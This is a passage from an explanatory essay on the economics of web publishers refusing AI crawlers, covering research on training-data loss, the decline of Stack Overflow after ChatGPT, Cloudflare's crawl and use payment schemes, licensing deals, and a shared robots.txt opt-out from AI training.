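The loss can be larger in a language with less other text to train on. In *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024), a group led by the National Library of Norway trained models with 7 billion parameters on two collections, one of about 40 billion words that left out books and newspapers controlled by publishers, and one of about 82 billion words that included them. Across 28 Norwegian tasks, the model trained on the larger collection scored 6.73% better on average.

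The group also trained the first model further on particular kinds of text. Training on newspapers alone raised its scores by 6.37%, while training on fiction lowered them by 1.4%. The newspaper figure may be somewhat too high because the comparison model had no extra training, though the fiction result shows that extra training didn't guarantee a gain.

When de la Rosa and colleagues started from Mistral 7B, a model already trained mainly on English, adding the Norwegian books and newspapers made very little difference. They suggest that Mistral had already been trained on enough text, or that its undisclosed training data included similar material. Either way, publishers have less power over a developer that already has a strong model than over one training a model from scratch.

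After seeing the results, some Norwegian rights-holders demanded that the agreements under which they had supplied text be reinterpreted, and the group could no longer release its models as planned. It removed about a billion words of newspaper text and trained new models. This took extra time and computing power, but the new models performed about as well as the old ones.

*The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) tests a more drastic case, in which a developer uses only public domain and openly licensed text. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens of such text beat older models trained with the same amount of computation on more than half of the tests. It trailed Qwen3 8B, but that newer model was trained on 36 trillion tokens.

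In a controlled comparison of smaller models, those trained on the open text did well in academic subjects but poorly in everyday common sense, possibly because the text includes few personal blogs, tutorials, or pages about hobbies and sports. Owners of such pages seldom refuse crawlers, however. Fan and colleagues found that personal blogs made up a larger share of their collection after they removed sites that refuse crawlers. Hobbyists may therefore have considerable bargaining power as a group, but they are not using it, and losing any one hobbyist's pages would matter little to a developer.

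Sites that refuse AI developers may matter more for obscure facts. SimpleQA is a set of short factual questions, some with answers on only a few websites. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a corrected version, dropped every question whose source pages belonged to publishers using AI controls, which cut the set by 30%, from 2,664 questions to 1,855. That is far more than the 8% of text that Fan and colleagues lost, but the two samples are very different, and a model may have learned some of the answers from other pages.

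### Old copies and fresh pages

Training collections usually keep pages gathered before a site's refusal, so the refusal doesn't remove any of a developer's old text. The Apertus project instead removed such pages from everything collected between 2013 and 2024.

A developer can use a trained model to generate text, known as synthetic data, and train later models on it. According to *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026), by the second or third generation nobody can trace whose work made the text possible.

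Developers can also buy access. Google signed a licensing deal with Reddit in February 2024, and OpenAI partnered with Stack Overflow the same year. Both sites had been open to crawlers for years, so the developers were probably paying for new posts, legal safety and convenient delivery.

For training, the value after refusal (s) is high for almost any single publisher, and it seems to have stayed high even when all the sites that had refused by January 2025 were missing together. It may not be high for answers about current events, because a developer has to keep fetching new pages for those. The training experiments don't measure what the developer would lose without those pages.

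News publishers refuse GPTBot more often than ChatGPT's search crawler, so they may be withholding the access that is less valuable to OpenAI. Refusing the search crawler would probably hurt OpenAI more than refusing GPTBot does, but it could also reduce visits to the publishers' sites.

### Stack Overflow and Reddit after ChatGPT

Posting on Stack Overflow fell after ChatGPT's release. *LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024) counts 543,533 answers in a period before the release and 425,391 in a period after it, a drop of 22%. These counts alone can't show how much of the drop would have happened without ChatGPT.

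*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) used difference-in-differences to compare Stack Overflow with similar sites that ChatGPT was less able to replace. It estimated that activity on Stack Overflow fell by 25%. An early version, *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023), compared Stack Overflow with its Russian and Chinese counterparts and two mathematics forums, and estimated a fall of 15.6%.

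The weakness of this comparison is that any other problem affecting only Stack Overflow would also count as an effect of ChatGPT. But *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (Burtch, Lee and Chen, 2024) found that questions fell most on topics where ChatGPT performs well, which a general decline of the site wouldn't explain. Newer users were the most likely to leave. Developer communities on the discussion site Reddit showed no decline over the same period. Burtch and colleagues think social ties protected those communities.

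In a newer study, *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) question how well earlier methods could measure such effects. They compared 26 Reddit communities that give factual advice, on subjects such as law or computer trouble, with 90 hobby communities over the same six calendar months before and after ChatGPT's release. Posts in the advice communities rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby communities, and the confidence interval excludes a fall of more than 3.4%.

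Ibrahim and Zaki then repeated the analysis for 66 earlier dates, when ChatGPT could have had no effect, and found false effects as large as many published ones. For example, posts in communities for idle curiosity, such as r/explainlikeimfive, were already falling by about 18% a year before ChatGPT's release, so the 18% fall afterward is not clear evidence that AI replaced people.

The placebo dates are also a reason for caution about the study's main result, because they produced false effects of about −12% to +10% for the advice communities. Ibrahim and Zaki estimate that their design can reliably detect only declines of 14% or more. The study is therefore good evidence against a large early fall on Reddit but weaker evidence against a small one.

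They also ran detection software on 274,411 posts to check whether AI-written posts had hidden a loss of human ones. Between 2021–22 and 2024–25, the share of machine-written posts grew by 2 to 3 percentage points more in advice communities than in hobby ones. A gap of about 5 points would have been needed to hide even the smallest fall that others had reported for Reddit, 8.3%. For the AI models hardest to detect, however, the margin of error extends past 5 points.

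AI search features may even increase activity in some communities. Ibrahim and Zaki cite a study by Zhang, Cui and Zhang, which found that Google's AI Overviews raised the number of comments by 12% in the Reddit communities that Google indexes, with no detectable change in the number of posts. ChatGPT probably caused much of the fall in activity at Stack Overflow, but other communities haven't necessarily had a similar fall.

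### Lost need and lost motive

People may post less because ChatGPT has already solved their problem, or because contributing no longer feels worthwhile. A better deal with AI developers could make contributing feel worthwhile again, but payment won't lead programmers to post questions that ChatGPT has already answered for them.

Much of the change at Stack Overflow seems to come from people having less need to ask questions there. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied more than two million questions from 2020 to 2025 and used AI to rate the difficulty of a sample of 54,600 questions about the programming language Python. The share of basic questions fell from about 33% before ChatGPT to 6.7% three years later, while the share of advanced ones rose from 15% to 53.8%. The code in the questions also became more complex.

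This pattern fits Gans's model, in which AI answers the easy questions and leaves the hard ones to people. But these are shares of a shrinking total, so if the total fell by more than about 72%, the number of advanced questions also fell, even though they had become the majority.

Han and colleagues' conclusion that easy questions disappeared mainly from popular topics, where AI models had plenty of old answers to learn from, is less certain. The weekly decline in the share of basic questions sped up by 0.13 percentage points in popular topics and by 0.11 in rare ones. The figure for rare topics is not statistically significant, but the two are so close that the data don't show much of a difference.

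The best place to look for lost motive is among the people who wrote the answers. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (Kim, Vitale and colleagues, 2026) sorted Stack Overflow's users by what they had posted in the year before ChatGPT's release. Users who had posted at least ten times, mostly answers, wrote significantly fewer answers in the year after. Those who had mostly asked questions asked fewer and answered more. Their answers came to resemble ChatGPT's, and other users accepted them less often.

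The habitual answerers may have become discouraged, but they also had fewer questions to answer. The community still valued them, accepting a larger share of their answers than before. Sorting users into answerers and askers may also have produced part of the pattern. Someone who answers unusually often one year will tend to answer less the next, while someone who only asked will tend to answer a little more. The sorting period ended on the day ChatGPT appeared, so this drift would have started the same day.

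People who no longer need a site can also lose their motive to contribute to it over time. Kim and colleagues cite research suggesting that contributors who get less help and company from others become less willing to share what they know. Even when everyone who leaves is satisfied, the public loses access to useful answers. An answer on Stack Overflow stays there for others to find and correct, while the same answer in a private chat helps only one person, and developers other than the one running the chatbot can't learn from it.

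### Wikipedia and the news

Wikipedia also depends on volunteers, but it seems to have changed less than Stack Overflow. Ibrahim and Zaki report that Lyu and colleagues (2025) found only limited effects on contributions to Wikipedia. Research cited by Kim and colleagues found that views and edits fell more for articles that overlapped heavily with ChatGPT's answers, which again suggests that AI replaces the kinds of content it produces well.

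AI can also help people contribute. Kim and colleagues describe interviews in which experienced Wikipedia editors said they used it to work on unfamiliar topics. Newcomers had less success, because their AI-assisted edits often broke the site's guidelines and other editors rejected them. If fewer newcomers become regular editors, the effect on Wikipedia may take years to appear.

Peyronnet's assumption that content shrinks with revenue fits professional publishers better than volunteers, but evidence from the news industry doesn't yet clearly support it. Zhao and Berman found that editorial and content jobs made up a growing share of large newspaper publishers' job postings. However, job postings don't show layoffs, and the study's main analysis predates AI Overviews. Publishers with savings or subscribers can also keep their newsrooms running for some time after their search income falls.

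### Researchers, archives and smaller developers

A site that blocks AI developers can also shut out people who had no part in the dispute. Many news publishers block Common Crawl's crawler, for example, but researchers and small developers also use its copies of web pages.

Smaller developers that try to follow the rules can lose much more than 8% of the web. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) describes a text collection for training a Dutch language model. Under EU copyright law, owners can opt out of text and data mining in any machine-readable form, but Common Crawl's filtering relies on signals such as robots.txt. To avoid text whose owners had objected in some other way, the project used only the parts of Common Crawl with permissive licences. It also left out text under licences that forbid commercial use or require others to share works based on it under the same terms. A large company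 that trained on the open web years ago can still benefit from that text, so this caution mostly limits newcomers.

Even research on refusals depends on archives. Kim and colleagues took their Stack Overflow data from the Internet Archive, and Ibrahim and Zaki used Arctic Shift, an archive of Reddit. Fan and colleagues identified the 20 sites that lost the most pages in their filtering, then used the Internet Archive to trace when those sites first refused AI crawlers. They had to leave out The Guardian because they couldn't get its old files from the Internet Archive. If more publishers keep out archives as well as AI crawlers, the effects of these refusals will be harder to study.

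## Payment for crawling and use

An AI developer can pay for a page without sending its user to the site, so money can replace visits when the developer's product answers the question itself. In the crawling game, a developer keeps returning value only if δ is at least c / (v − s), where c is the cost of returning value, v is what access is worth to the developer, and s is what the developer would keep after a refusal. A payment scheme can raise v, lower c or lower s. It can also help sites notice when a developer takes more than it pays for. The schemes that Cloudflare, publishers and Microsoft have set up differ mainly in which of these they do.

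### Blocking first, then a price

Cloudflare began by restricting AI crawlers' access to websites. Its customers had been able to block all AI crawlers with one click since July 2024, according to The Decoder. On 1 July 2025, Cloudflare made blocking training crawlers the default for new sites. "If you don't have scarcity, there's no market," Cloudflare's Stephanie Cohen said in explaining the change on the podcast The Rebooting Show.

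Unlike a line in robots.txt, a network block forces the developer to find the material elsewhere. Blocking by default also makes many owners refuse at once, which no single owner could arrange. But it doesn't make most facts scarce. If a fifth of sites use Cloudflare and three unrelated sites report the same fact, the chance that all three are Cloudflare customers is less than 1%.

On the same day Cloudflare opened a private test of Pay Per Crawl. Cloudflare's *Introducing Pay Per Crawl (private beta)* (2025) and PPC Land describe how it works:

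1. The owner sets one price for the whole site and decides, for each crawler, whether to admit it free, charge it or block it.
2. When a crawler on the paying list requests a page, Cloudflare answers with code 402, "Payment Required", which the web's designers had reserved for future payment systems and hardly anyone had used.
3. The crawler can signal in its request that it accepts the price.
4. Cloudflare delivers the page, confirms the charge, bills the crawler's operator and passes the money to the owner.

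Automatic billing mostly lowers the cost of making a deal. A licence worth $50 a year doesn't justify an hour of a lawyer's time, so without automatic billing a small site and a large developer would never trade, even if both would gain. But a developer can treat the 402 as an ordinary refusal and use another page. A developer that can do without the page won't pay more than v − s for it, however smoothly the billing works.

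### A page fetched once and used a thousand times

Within a year, Cloudflare had decided that it was charging for the wrong thing. Conroy, in *Making AI search smarter*, points out that a crawler may fetch a page once and an AI system may then cite it in thousands of answers, while another page gets fetched over and over and never used. Take two invented pages and a price of half a cent:

| Page | Fetches | Answers that use it | Income if developers pay per fetch | Income if they pay per use |
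|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide to a new tax rule | 1 | 1,000 | $0.005 | $5.00 |
| Shop's stock list | 1,000 | 1 | $5.00 | $0.005 |

If the guide's owner charged $5 for the single fetch, the developer would have to pay before it knew whether anyone would ask about the tax rule. Suppose one page in a thousand turns out to be worth $5 to the developer and nobody needs the rest. Paying $5 for each would mean spending $5,000 on material worth $5, so the developer would offer at most the average value of a page, half a cent. A flat price per fetch therefore underpays the publishers of the best pages, who leave first in Peyronnet's model.

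Sites that charge per fetch would also earn less from fetches as crawlers became more efficient. Cloudflare estimates that more than half of legitimate crawling re-fetches pages that haven't changed. If developers stopped doing this, the sites could lose half of this income, though their pages would be as useful as before.

More importantly, a developer that pays per fetch can pay once and reuse the page for years, while a contract that charges per use can also cover stored copies, even after the site has shut the crawler out. This lowers s. In the crawling game with v = 10, c = 2 and s = 7, the developer needs a δ of at least 0.67. If it also owes 2 for continuing to use its stored copies, s falls to 5 and the threshold falls to 0.40.

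However, a site can count fetches in its own log, but only the developer can count uses. Suppose the site notices under-reporting with probability q in each round. With s = 5, the formula for imperfect detection gives a threshold of 0.40 if the site always notices and 0.87 if it notices one time in ten. The threshold is 0.67 for a charge per fetch, which the site can check every time. So in this example, payment per use is sturdier only if someone catches at least a third of the under-reporting.

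Cloudflare has started with two small partners. Ceramic.ai, a search company, pays publishers when their content appears in its results. It also tells them which queries returned their content, which page and snippet it showed, and their average ranking. You.com lets agents buy a single piece of premium content when they need it, without an advance commitment. Conroy calls this an experiment, and PPC Land notes that Cloudflare disclosed no prices for either arrangement.

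Pay Per Use entered beta on 30 September 2026. Under the system described in Cloudflare's *Pay Per Use* (2026), AI companies report when they use a publisher's content, and Cloudflare handles the bills and payouts. Publishers therefore depend on the buyer's own count. A publisher could check that count by running its own searches and seeing whether the results appear in the report. Ceramic's reports make this easier, but few small sites would have the time. Ceramic and You.com are also far smaller than Google or OpenAI, so their willingness to pay is weak evidence that the largest users of web pages would join.

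Cloudflare had suggested a third unit of payment in 2025. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, compared an AI system's knowledge to a block of Swiss cheese and proposed paying for content according to how well it fills the holes. This resembles the Shapley value, whereas payment per use rewards content that answers popular questions. The first report of a rare drug reaction may add a great deal to what an AI system can answer, yet be used only a few dozen times. Prince admitted that Cloudflare didn't yet know how to score content this way.

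### Agents that pay, and hints that sell

Cloudflare has a separate product for programs that need immediate access to a resource. *Announcing the Monetization Gateway* (Lohe, 2026) describes a system that lets a site charge for a web page, a dataset or a software tool. Payments settle in stablecoins, digital tokens meant to keep a steady value, usually one US dollar.

The gateway entered a closed beta on 30 September 2026, and US-based sellers can apply to join. Cloudflare's *Monetization Gateway beta* (2026) lists its first users, including Ceramic.ai, the investors' social network Stocktwits and Cloudflare's own service for reaching AI models. They charge for data, software tools and the use of models rather than for articles. This fits the crawling game, because yesterday's stock-market posts are worth little today. A refused agent is left with almost nothing of value, so the seller can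 insist on payment.

Developers are also starting to pay for information about pages. *Cloudflare CEO Likens AI Agent Optimization To A New Version Of SEO* (Southern, 2026) reports Prince's statement that OpenAI pays for hints that tell its crawler when pages change. These hints spare both sides fetches of unchanged pages, and they give developers more reason to stay on good terms with sites, because a stored copy can't supply them. Sites may also charge agents less for honestly explaining why they are visiting, since server logs can't reveal this.

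### What happened on 15 September

None of these products solves the problem of mixed-use crawlers such as Googlebot. In July 2026 Cloudflare announced a plan that would have forced a resolution.

Cloudflare gave every customer, including those on the free plan, separate controls for search, agent and training crawlers. According to its *New options to manage AI traffic*, from 15 September new sites would by default block training crawlers and agent fetchers on pages with advertisements. The training block would also cover mixed-use crawlers. Lee and Becker explained that an advertisement is a sign that the owner wants a person to see the page. They added that existing customers who had chosen to refuse training would also block Googlebot, Applebot and BingBot unless they opted out, and they urged companies to run a separate crawler for each purpose.

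If the plan had worked, a large part of Cloudflare's network would have blocked Googlebot together, making Google's results visibly worse, which no single site could do alone. But each owner would still have done better by opting out while the others kept blocking, because its pages would have replaced the blocked ones in the results.

Cloudflare gave way before the date arrived. In August, Lee, in *Say it once*, set out four conditions under which a mixed-use crawler could keep its access to sites that refuse training:

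- It must respect a "no training" preference in robots.txt.
- Its operator must let sites opt out of AI summaries.
- The operator must show owners which of their pages were available for training, and how search used their content.
- The operator must show publicly that refusing training does not hurt a site's ordinary search results.

Cloudflare also changed its default settings. New customers who say they earn money from advertising start with training disallowed, and all others start with no blocks. New sites without advertising therefore get less protection than under the default Cloudflare introduced in July 2025.

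On 15 September, Cloudflare added the new option and gave mixed-use crawlers that cooperate the label "Accountable". Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) presents this as a model shared with Apple, Google and Microsoft. Rijo (2026), in *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training*, lists the four settings that owners now have for training:

| Setting | Crawlers used only for training | Googlebot, Applebot and BingBot |
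|---|---|---|
| Allow | Admitted | Admitted |
| Disallow AI Training | Blocked | Admitted for search, with a request not to train |
| Block on pages with ads | Blocked on those pages | Blocked on those pages |
| Block | Blocked | Blocked, with loss of search listings |

As of 27 September, Google, Microsoft and Apple each still used one crawler for both search and AI training. Southern (2026), in *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot*, reports that Google and Apple honour training opt-outs. From early 2027, Microsoft aims to support the robots.txt rule that disallows training. Until then, BingBot can fetch pages from a site that has the rule without reading it. Rijo points out that even afterwards the fetch goes through, so the site depends on the operator to keep its word not to train on the pages.

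Cloudflare's retreat is to be expected given the condition for a believable threat. Rijo reports that 17% of Cloudflare's sites refuse AI training but fewer than 1% refuse search. Carrying out the threat would have imposed a loss on customers who had never asked for it, and Google could work that out.

The plan may still have won owners a page-by-page record of what an operator made available for training, which would show them much more than their logs do if operators supply it. The opt-out from training was less of a concession, since Google had offered one since 2023. None of the four conditions requires anyone to pay. An owner can now refuse training without losing search visits, but Google has no more reason than before to make an offer. In July 2026, Weiss and colleagues had hoped to bring the share of mixed-use crawling down to zero within a year, but the September arrangement removes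 much of the pressure to do so.

### Licences, one publisher at a time

Most of the money publishers are known to have received comes from contracts they negotiated directly. Weiss and colleagues count more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023. News Corp's deal with OpenAI, worth more than $250 million over five years, is one of the largest. Google reportedly pays Reddit about $60 million a year, and Amazon reportedly pays The New York Times $20 million to $25 million.

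These payments are large, but they make up a small share of publishers' revenue. Amazon's fee, for example, is about 1% of The New York Times's revenue. Weiss and colleagues think licences are unlikely to fully replace the income publishers have lost from visits, advertising and sales commissions. Cloudflare wants a market in content to succeed, so it has no obvious reason to understate what licences could earn.

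A licence raises v by giving the developer convenient delivery and protection from a lawsuit. It can also lower s by forbidding the use of old copies after it expires. With a contract, the two sides can rely on a court to enforce the exchange instead of trusting each other to cooperate in the next round.

Fifty payment agreements leave out nearly everyone who publishes online. A local newsroom or a hobbyist has too little text to make negotiation worthwhile for a developer. Volunteers can go unpaid even when a site sells their work. For example, Google pays Reddit but not the people who wrote the posts.

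### Common terms and joint bargaining

Really Simple Licensing (RSL) is meant to let small sites set terms for AI developers without negotiating. Reddit, Yahoo, People Inc., Medium and others backed it at its launch in September 2025. A site owner adds a line to robots.txt that points to a machine-readable file of licensing terms. The terms can be free use, use with credit, a subscription, a price per crawl, or a price each time an AI system uses the page in an answer. Peyronnet's equations do not include this option.

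By itself, the RSL file only makes it easier to reach a deal. A crawler can ignore it as easily as any other line in robots.txt, so RSL needs a network provider to block crawlers that don't pay. The price per answer has the same weakness as Pay Per Use, because the developer counts the answers it has to pay for. When RSL launched, no major AI developer had agreed to pay through it.

The RSL Collective, a non-profit that owners can join for free, is meant to bargain for its members and distribute the royalties. Its founders took the idea from the societies that collect fees for songwriters when a bar or radio station plays their music. Websites are in a somewhat weaker position than songwriters, because an AI developer can do without most individual pages and its legal need for a licence is still in dispute. A radio station needs most of the popular songs, and playing them without a licence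 is plainly unlawful in most countries.

A collective can remove substitutes. Suppose ten newspapers report the same court ruling, and a developer gains 10 from having any one of the reports. If nine papers allow free access, the tenth can charge nothing. If all ten refuse free access together, they can ask for up to 10, or 1 each. But one paper could then sell its report alone for 5 instead of taking its share of 1. Like the students in Fehr and Gächter's experiment, the papers need a way to penalize defection. RSL's collective is non-exclusive, so members may still sell separately, and those most likely to get a good separate offer are the ones the others need most.

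In early 2026, the BBC, the Financial Times, The Guardian, Sky News and the Telegraph founded a coalition called SPUR (Standards for Publisher Usage Rights) to agree on technical standards and licensing principles. Competition law generally prevents rivals from fixing prices together, which limits how far such a group can act as a union. Common standards can still help, because a developer finds it harder to play publishers off against each other when they all ask for the same records. The standards do little about s unless the members also close their pages at the same time.

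Microsoft runs a market called the Publisher Content Marketplace, which it announced in February 2026. Publishers set their terms, AI companies buy access, and publishers receive reports on how buyers used their work. The Associated Press, Condé Nast and People Inc. helped design it, and Yahoo was an early buyer. People Inc.'s chief executive has compared Microsoft's payments per use to ordering from a menu, and his company's flat-fee deal with OpenAI to a buffet.

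A marketplace makes it easier for publishers and AI developers to find each other, and its operator can keep records that neither side controls. Microsoft's marketplace can do this when Yahoo is the buyer. The records are less reassuring when Microsoft buys content for its own chatbot, because it is then reporting on its own purchases. Microsoft also operates BingBot, which publishers can hardly refuse, so it pays for some uses of their pages while getting others free.

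### Small sites and small sums

Critics of payment schemes often object that the money will go to large publishers, as it clearly does with direct licences. Automatic payment could address this objection because adding one more site costs a network provider little. Ceramic says its model will let "millions of content owners" opt in.

That would bring small sites into the market without making them much money. At half a cent per use, a hobbyist whose pages appear in 2,000 answers a month would get $10. That may be a fair price for what the pages add, but many hobbyists write to be read, and a link would serve them better. Payment per use is more promising for a local newsroom, which has wages to pay and facts that nobody else has gathered, provided that enough people ask about its town.

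### One company in the middle

Cloudflare now decides which crawlers to treat as trustworthy, enforces that decision across more than a fifth of the web's domains, bills the developers and pays the publishers. Nearly 80% of leading AI companies are also its customers, according to Weiss and colleagues. Lee and Becker describe the loss of trusted status across its network as "a deterrent with teeth", and this power worries people who don't want any private company to hold it.

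The events of 2026 give the objection some support. Cloudflare announced one rule for mixed-use crawlers in July, another in August and the final one in September, after agreeing on an approach with three of the largest technology companies. Rijo found that one of Cloudflare's help pages still described the July rule afterwards. Under the final version, a site that picks "Disallow AI Training" blocks the training crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon but trusts Google, Apple and Microsoft not to train on its content. The difference is reasonable because those three send search visits, but a new search company might have no clear way to earn the same trust.

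Cloudflare can answer that customers may change any setting or leave, that it publishes the conditions for cooperating crawlers, and that it has competitors. The Defiant reports that Amazon Web Services began letting publishers charge agents per request in June 2026, a month before Cloudflare announced its gateway. Both use x402, an open payment protocol, so an agent that can pay through one should be able to pay through the other.

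These answers are reasonable on payment but weaker on trust. A common record of how crawlers behave across a fifth of the web is useful because one company keeps it. The danger would be smaller if crawlers could appeal against a bad label and carry a good one to other networks. Lee and Becker concede that their system of passing on trust may not reach beyond "the users who can afford to be identifiable", which may exclude a student running a small research crawler.

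### The price of entry for small developers

Charges could also shut out newcomers while barely affecting the largest developers. A single monthly collection from Common Crawl contains more than two billion pages. At a tenth of a cent per page, fetching them would cost over $2 million, which a large developer could pay easily and a university group could not. Newcomers would also have to pay for pages that established companies had already collected for free.

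Pay Per Crawl lets site owners choose which crawlers to charge, and RSL lets them offer some uses for free. But Lawenda's audit suggests that few owners change default settings, so most exceptions for researchers and archives will exist only if Cloudflare or another provider includes them in its defaults.

A start-up charged per fetch has to pay before it has any users, and under a flat licence it has to pay even more up front. If it is charged per use, its payments grow with its business, and You.com's arrangement requires no commitment in advance. Payment per use is therefore probably the fairest scheme for answer services, both to newcomers and to publishers with good pages. It is hard to apply to training, because nobody can trace a model's answer back to particular pages.

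## Shared opt-out signals, regulators and courts

A site's refusal gives it little bargaining power if a developer can ignore or get around it. Cloudflare enforces refusals only for its own customers, so publishers have also looked for rules that would bind developers on every site. In late 2026, four large developers offered a voluntary rule. Regulators, lawmakers and courts have been working on rules that carry penalties.

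### One rule for four developers

On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each announced that they would honour a single robots.txt rule against AI training. Kevin Kelley of Anthropic had written the specification. He submitted it to the IETF the same day and told a mailing list that Anthropic had begun building support for it. An owner who wants to refuse training on a whole site writes two lines:

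```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
```

The first line of such a rule normally names a crawler. Here it names a use of the page, which Kelley calls a policy token. Owners can make exceptions in the usual way, so a third line reading "Allow: /press-kit/" would permit training on the press kit alone. Kelley kept the existing format because programs that read robots.txt skip names they don't know. Google's program, for example, discards whole lines of an unfamiliar kind (Sasson, 2026, *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*).

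Rijo gives the timetable for each company:

| Developer | Starts to honour the rule | Effect on its other controls |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1 February 2027 | Replaces two older Microsoft tags |
| Google | Early 2027 | Also counts as refusing Google-Extended |
| OpenAI | "In the coming months" | Rules for GPTBot stay in force |
| Anthropic | Work has begun, no date | – |

The main advantage of a shared rule is that owners no longer have to keep up with crawler names. IPTC found that 38.1% of news publishers refused GPTBot, but only 16.7% refused the research institute AI2's crawler and 16.3% refused the training crawler of Cohere, a smaller developer. Evidently, many publishers that object to training have never listed the less famous crawlers. A shared rule would cover those crawlers too, but only if their operators adopted it, and neither AI2 nor Cohere is among the four.

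### What the rule covers

Kelley's draft defines training as using material to change the learned parameters of a generative AI model, according to Kessler (2026) in *One robots.txt line, four AI companies*. Under this definition, reading a page to answer a question is not training, and neither is using pages to rank search results. Deutscher (2026) notes in *Google, Anthropic and others to support new AI crawling opt-out standard* that the rule also exempts models that "perform exclusively non-generative tasks".

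So the rule covers training but not AI answers, the use that reduces visits to publishers' sites. Judging by the experiments of Fan and colleagues, developers can more easily do without the sites that refuse when training models than when answering questions. This probably made the promise easier to make.

Grounding means supplying a model with retrieved pages as it writes an answer. Google and Microsoft handle it in opposite ways. Google says it will treat the shared rule as a refusal of Google-Extended unless the site mentions Google-Extended separately, according to a company post quoted in *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control* (Schwartz, 2026). Google-Extended covers both the training of Google's Gemini models and grounding in the Gemini app, and Sasson found no documented way to refuse one and keep the other. A site owner can allow Google-Extended with a separate rule, but this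 appears to permit training as well. A publisher that uses the shared rule only to stay out of training could therefore disappear from Gemini's cited answers. Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode have their own setting.

*Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls* (Schwartz, 2026) explains that a publisher can refuse to let Microsoft train on its articles and still let Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, cite them. The publisher can also allow grounding in Microsoft's own products but refuse it in the grounding services that Microsoft sells to other companies. Refusing the latter closes one route by which a page could reach a developer that the publisher has refused.

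But Microsoft's change could surprise owners who relied on its older controls, two page tags called NoArchive and NoCache. Microsoft will stop treating these tags as AI controls on 1 March 2027. Even before then, once it finds one of the new preferences on a site, it will ignore the old tags on every page there. An owner who converts ten pages out of a thousand could open the other 990 to grounding. Microsoft offers a temporary setting for the transition, from 15 December 2026 to 30 September 2027, but owners have to know about it.

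The shared rule also allows developers to fetch a page as long as they don't train on it, which makes breaches harder to detect. If robots.txt closes a site to GPTBot, a later GPTBot request in the server log is evidence that something went wrong. But if the site relies on the shared rule alone, the same request is allowed, and the owner can't tell from the log whether OpenAI trained on the page. Keeping the old rules for named crawlers gives owners a refusal they can check. Sasson recommends keeping them because none of the companies he covers honours the shared rule yet.

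Under Kelley's draft, a rule for all crawlers doesn't count as a preference about training either. Reuters and Time use such a rule to ask every crawler not on an approved list to stay out, so the missing preference matters mostly for the crawlers they admit, such as Googlebot and BingBot. To use the shared rule to refuse training by the companies that run these crawlers, the publishers would have to add the two lines.

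### The standards group that was already at work

The four developers took up Kelley's draft while AI Preferences, a working group the IETF had started nearly two years earlier, was still negotiating a broader standard. Its members have discussed how a site might refuse training while staying in search, and whether sites should be able to state separate preferences about answers. IPTC (2025) lists Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Meta, Mozilla, Cloudflare and Common Crawl among the participants at a drafting session in London in July 2025.

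The IETF has explained why the group focuses on what a page is used for rather than whether AI is involved. Search engines use AI at many stages, even when users see no generated text, so a site that refused all AI might unintentionally refuse search. Uses such as training a model and showing someone an answer are easier to tell apart.

*AI Preference Attachment* (Illyes and Thomson, 2026), the group's own draft, uses a different format. A site would add the line "Content-Usage: train-ai=n" to robots.txt or to the header that its server sends with each page. A company that collects pages for others could store the preference from the header with its copy of the page. Kelley's token is only in robots.txt, which a buyer of copied pages may never see.

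Kelley's draft is an individual submission that the IETF has not approved, and it expires on 3 May 2027. Alex Springer, technical lead at the publishers' coalition SPUR, called the companies' joint backing of an unreviewed draft "the antithesis" of the standards process, according to Abu-Fadel. *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026) also faults the announcements for omitting the standards work and the wider policy debates about AI, search and competition.

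Google argues in its defence that website owners can start using the group's definition of training while its members continue to discuss the rest. This helps owners, since a complete standard might take years. But the developers now have the part that requires them to give up the least, so they have less reason to hurry over the harder question of AI-generated answers.

### Why four developers might promise together

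A developer that gives up training on refusing sites may fall behind if its rivals don't. A small game with invented payoffs shows how a joint announcement could help. Each of two developers decides whether to honour the rule, and the table shows what one of them gets:

| | The other honours it | The other ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Honour | 4 | 1 |
| Ignore | 3 | 2 |

A developer that ignores the rule while the other honours it gets 5 if nobody finds out and 1 if somebody does. In this example both are equally likely, so it gets 3 on average.

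Here each developer does best by doing what the other does. They could settle on both honouring the rule or both ignoring it, and each prefers that both honour it. A developer should honour the rule if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do so. A public announcement by both can serve as a coordination device by raising that expectation, but it would achieve nothing in the prisoner's dilemma.

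The chance of exposure determines which of the two games the developers are playing. If it falls below one in four, ignoring the rule has an average payoff above 4 even when the other developer honours it. Each then does better by ignoring the rule whatever the other does, and they are back in the prisoner's dilemma. Exposure would have to come from employees, regulators or documents disclosed in a lawsuit. The promise makes exposure more damaging, because any of these four developers would have to explain why it broke its word, whereas a developer that never promised anything can argue about what robots.txt means.

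Meta is the most important company that has not committed to the token, though a spokesperson said it strongly supports publishers' ability to express preferences. In 2025 Meta also declined to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all signed. According to Google's post, the code recognises robots.txt as a main way for sites to state their preferences, so these four had already promised part of what they are promising now.

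### What publishers object to

Springer objects that the draft permits training unless a site opts out. Kelley describes it slightly differently, saying that a robots.txt file without the token expresses no preference. In practice, a developer that finds no preference will presumably train on the page, so Springer is right about the effect. The default matters a great deal because, as Lawenda found, few site owners ever change one. Web hosts could make the biggest difference, since any of them could add the two lines to thousands of customers' robots.txt files at once.

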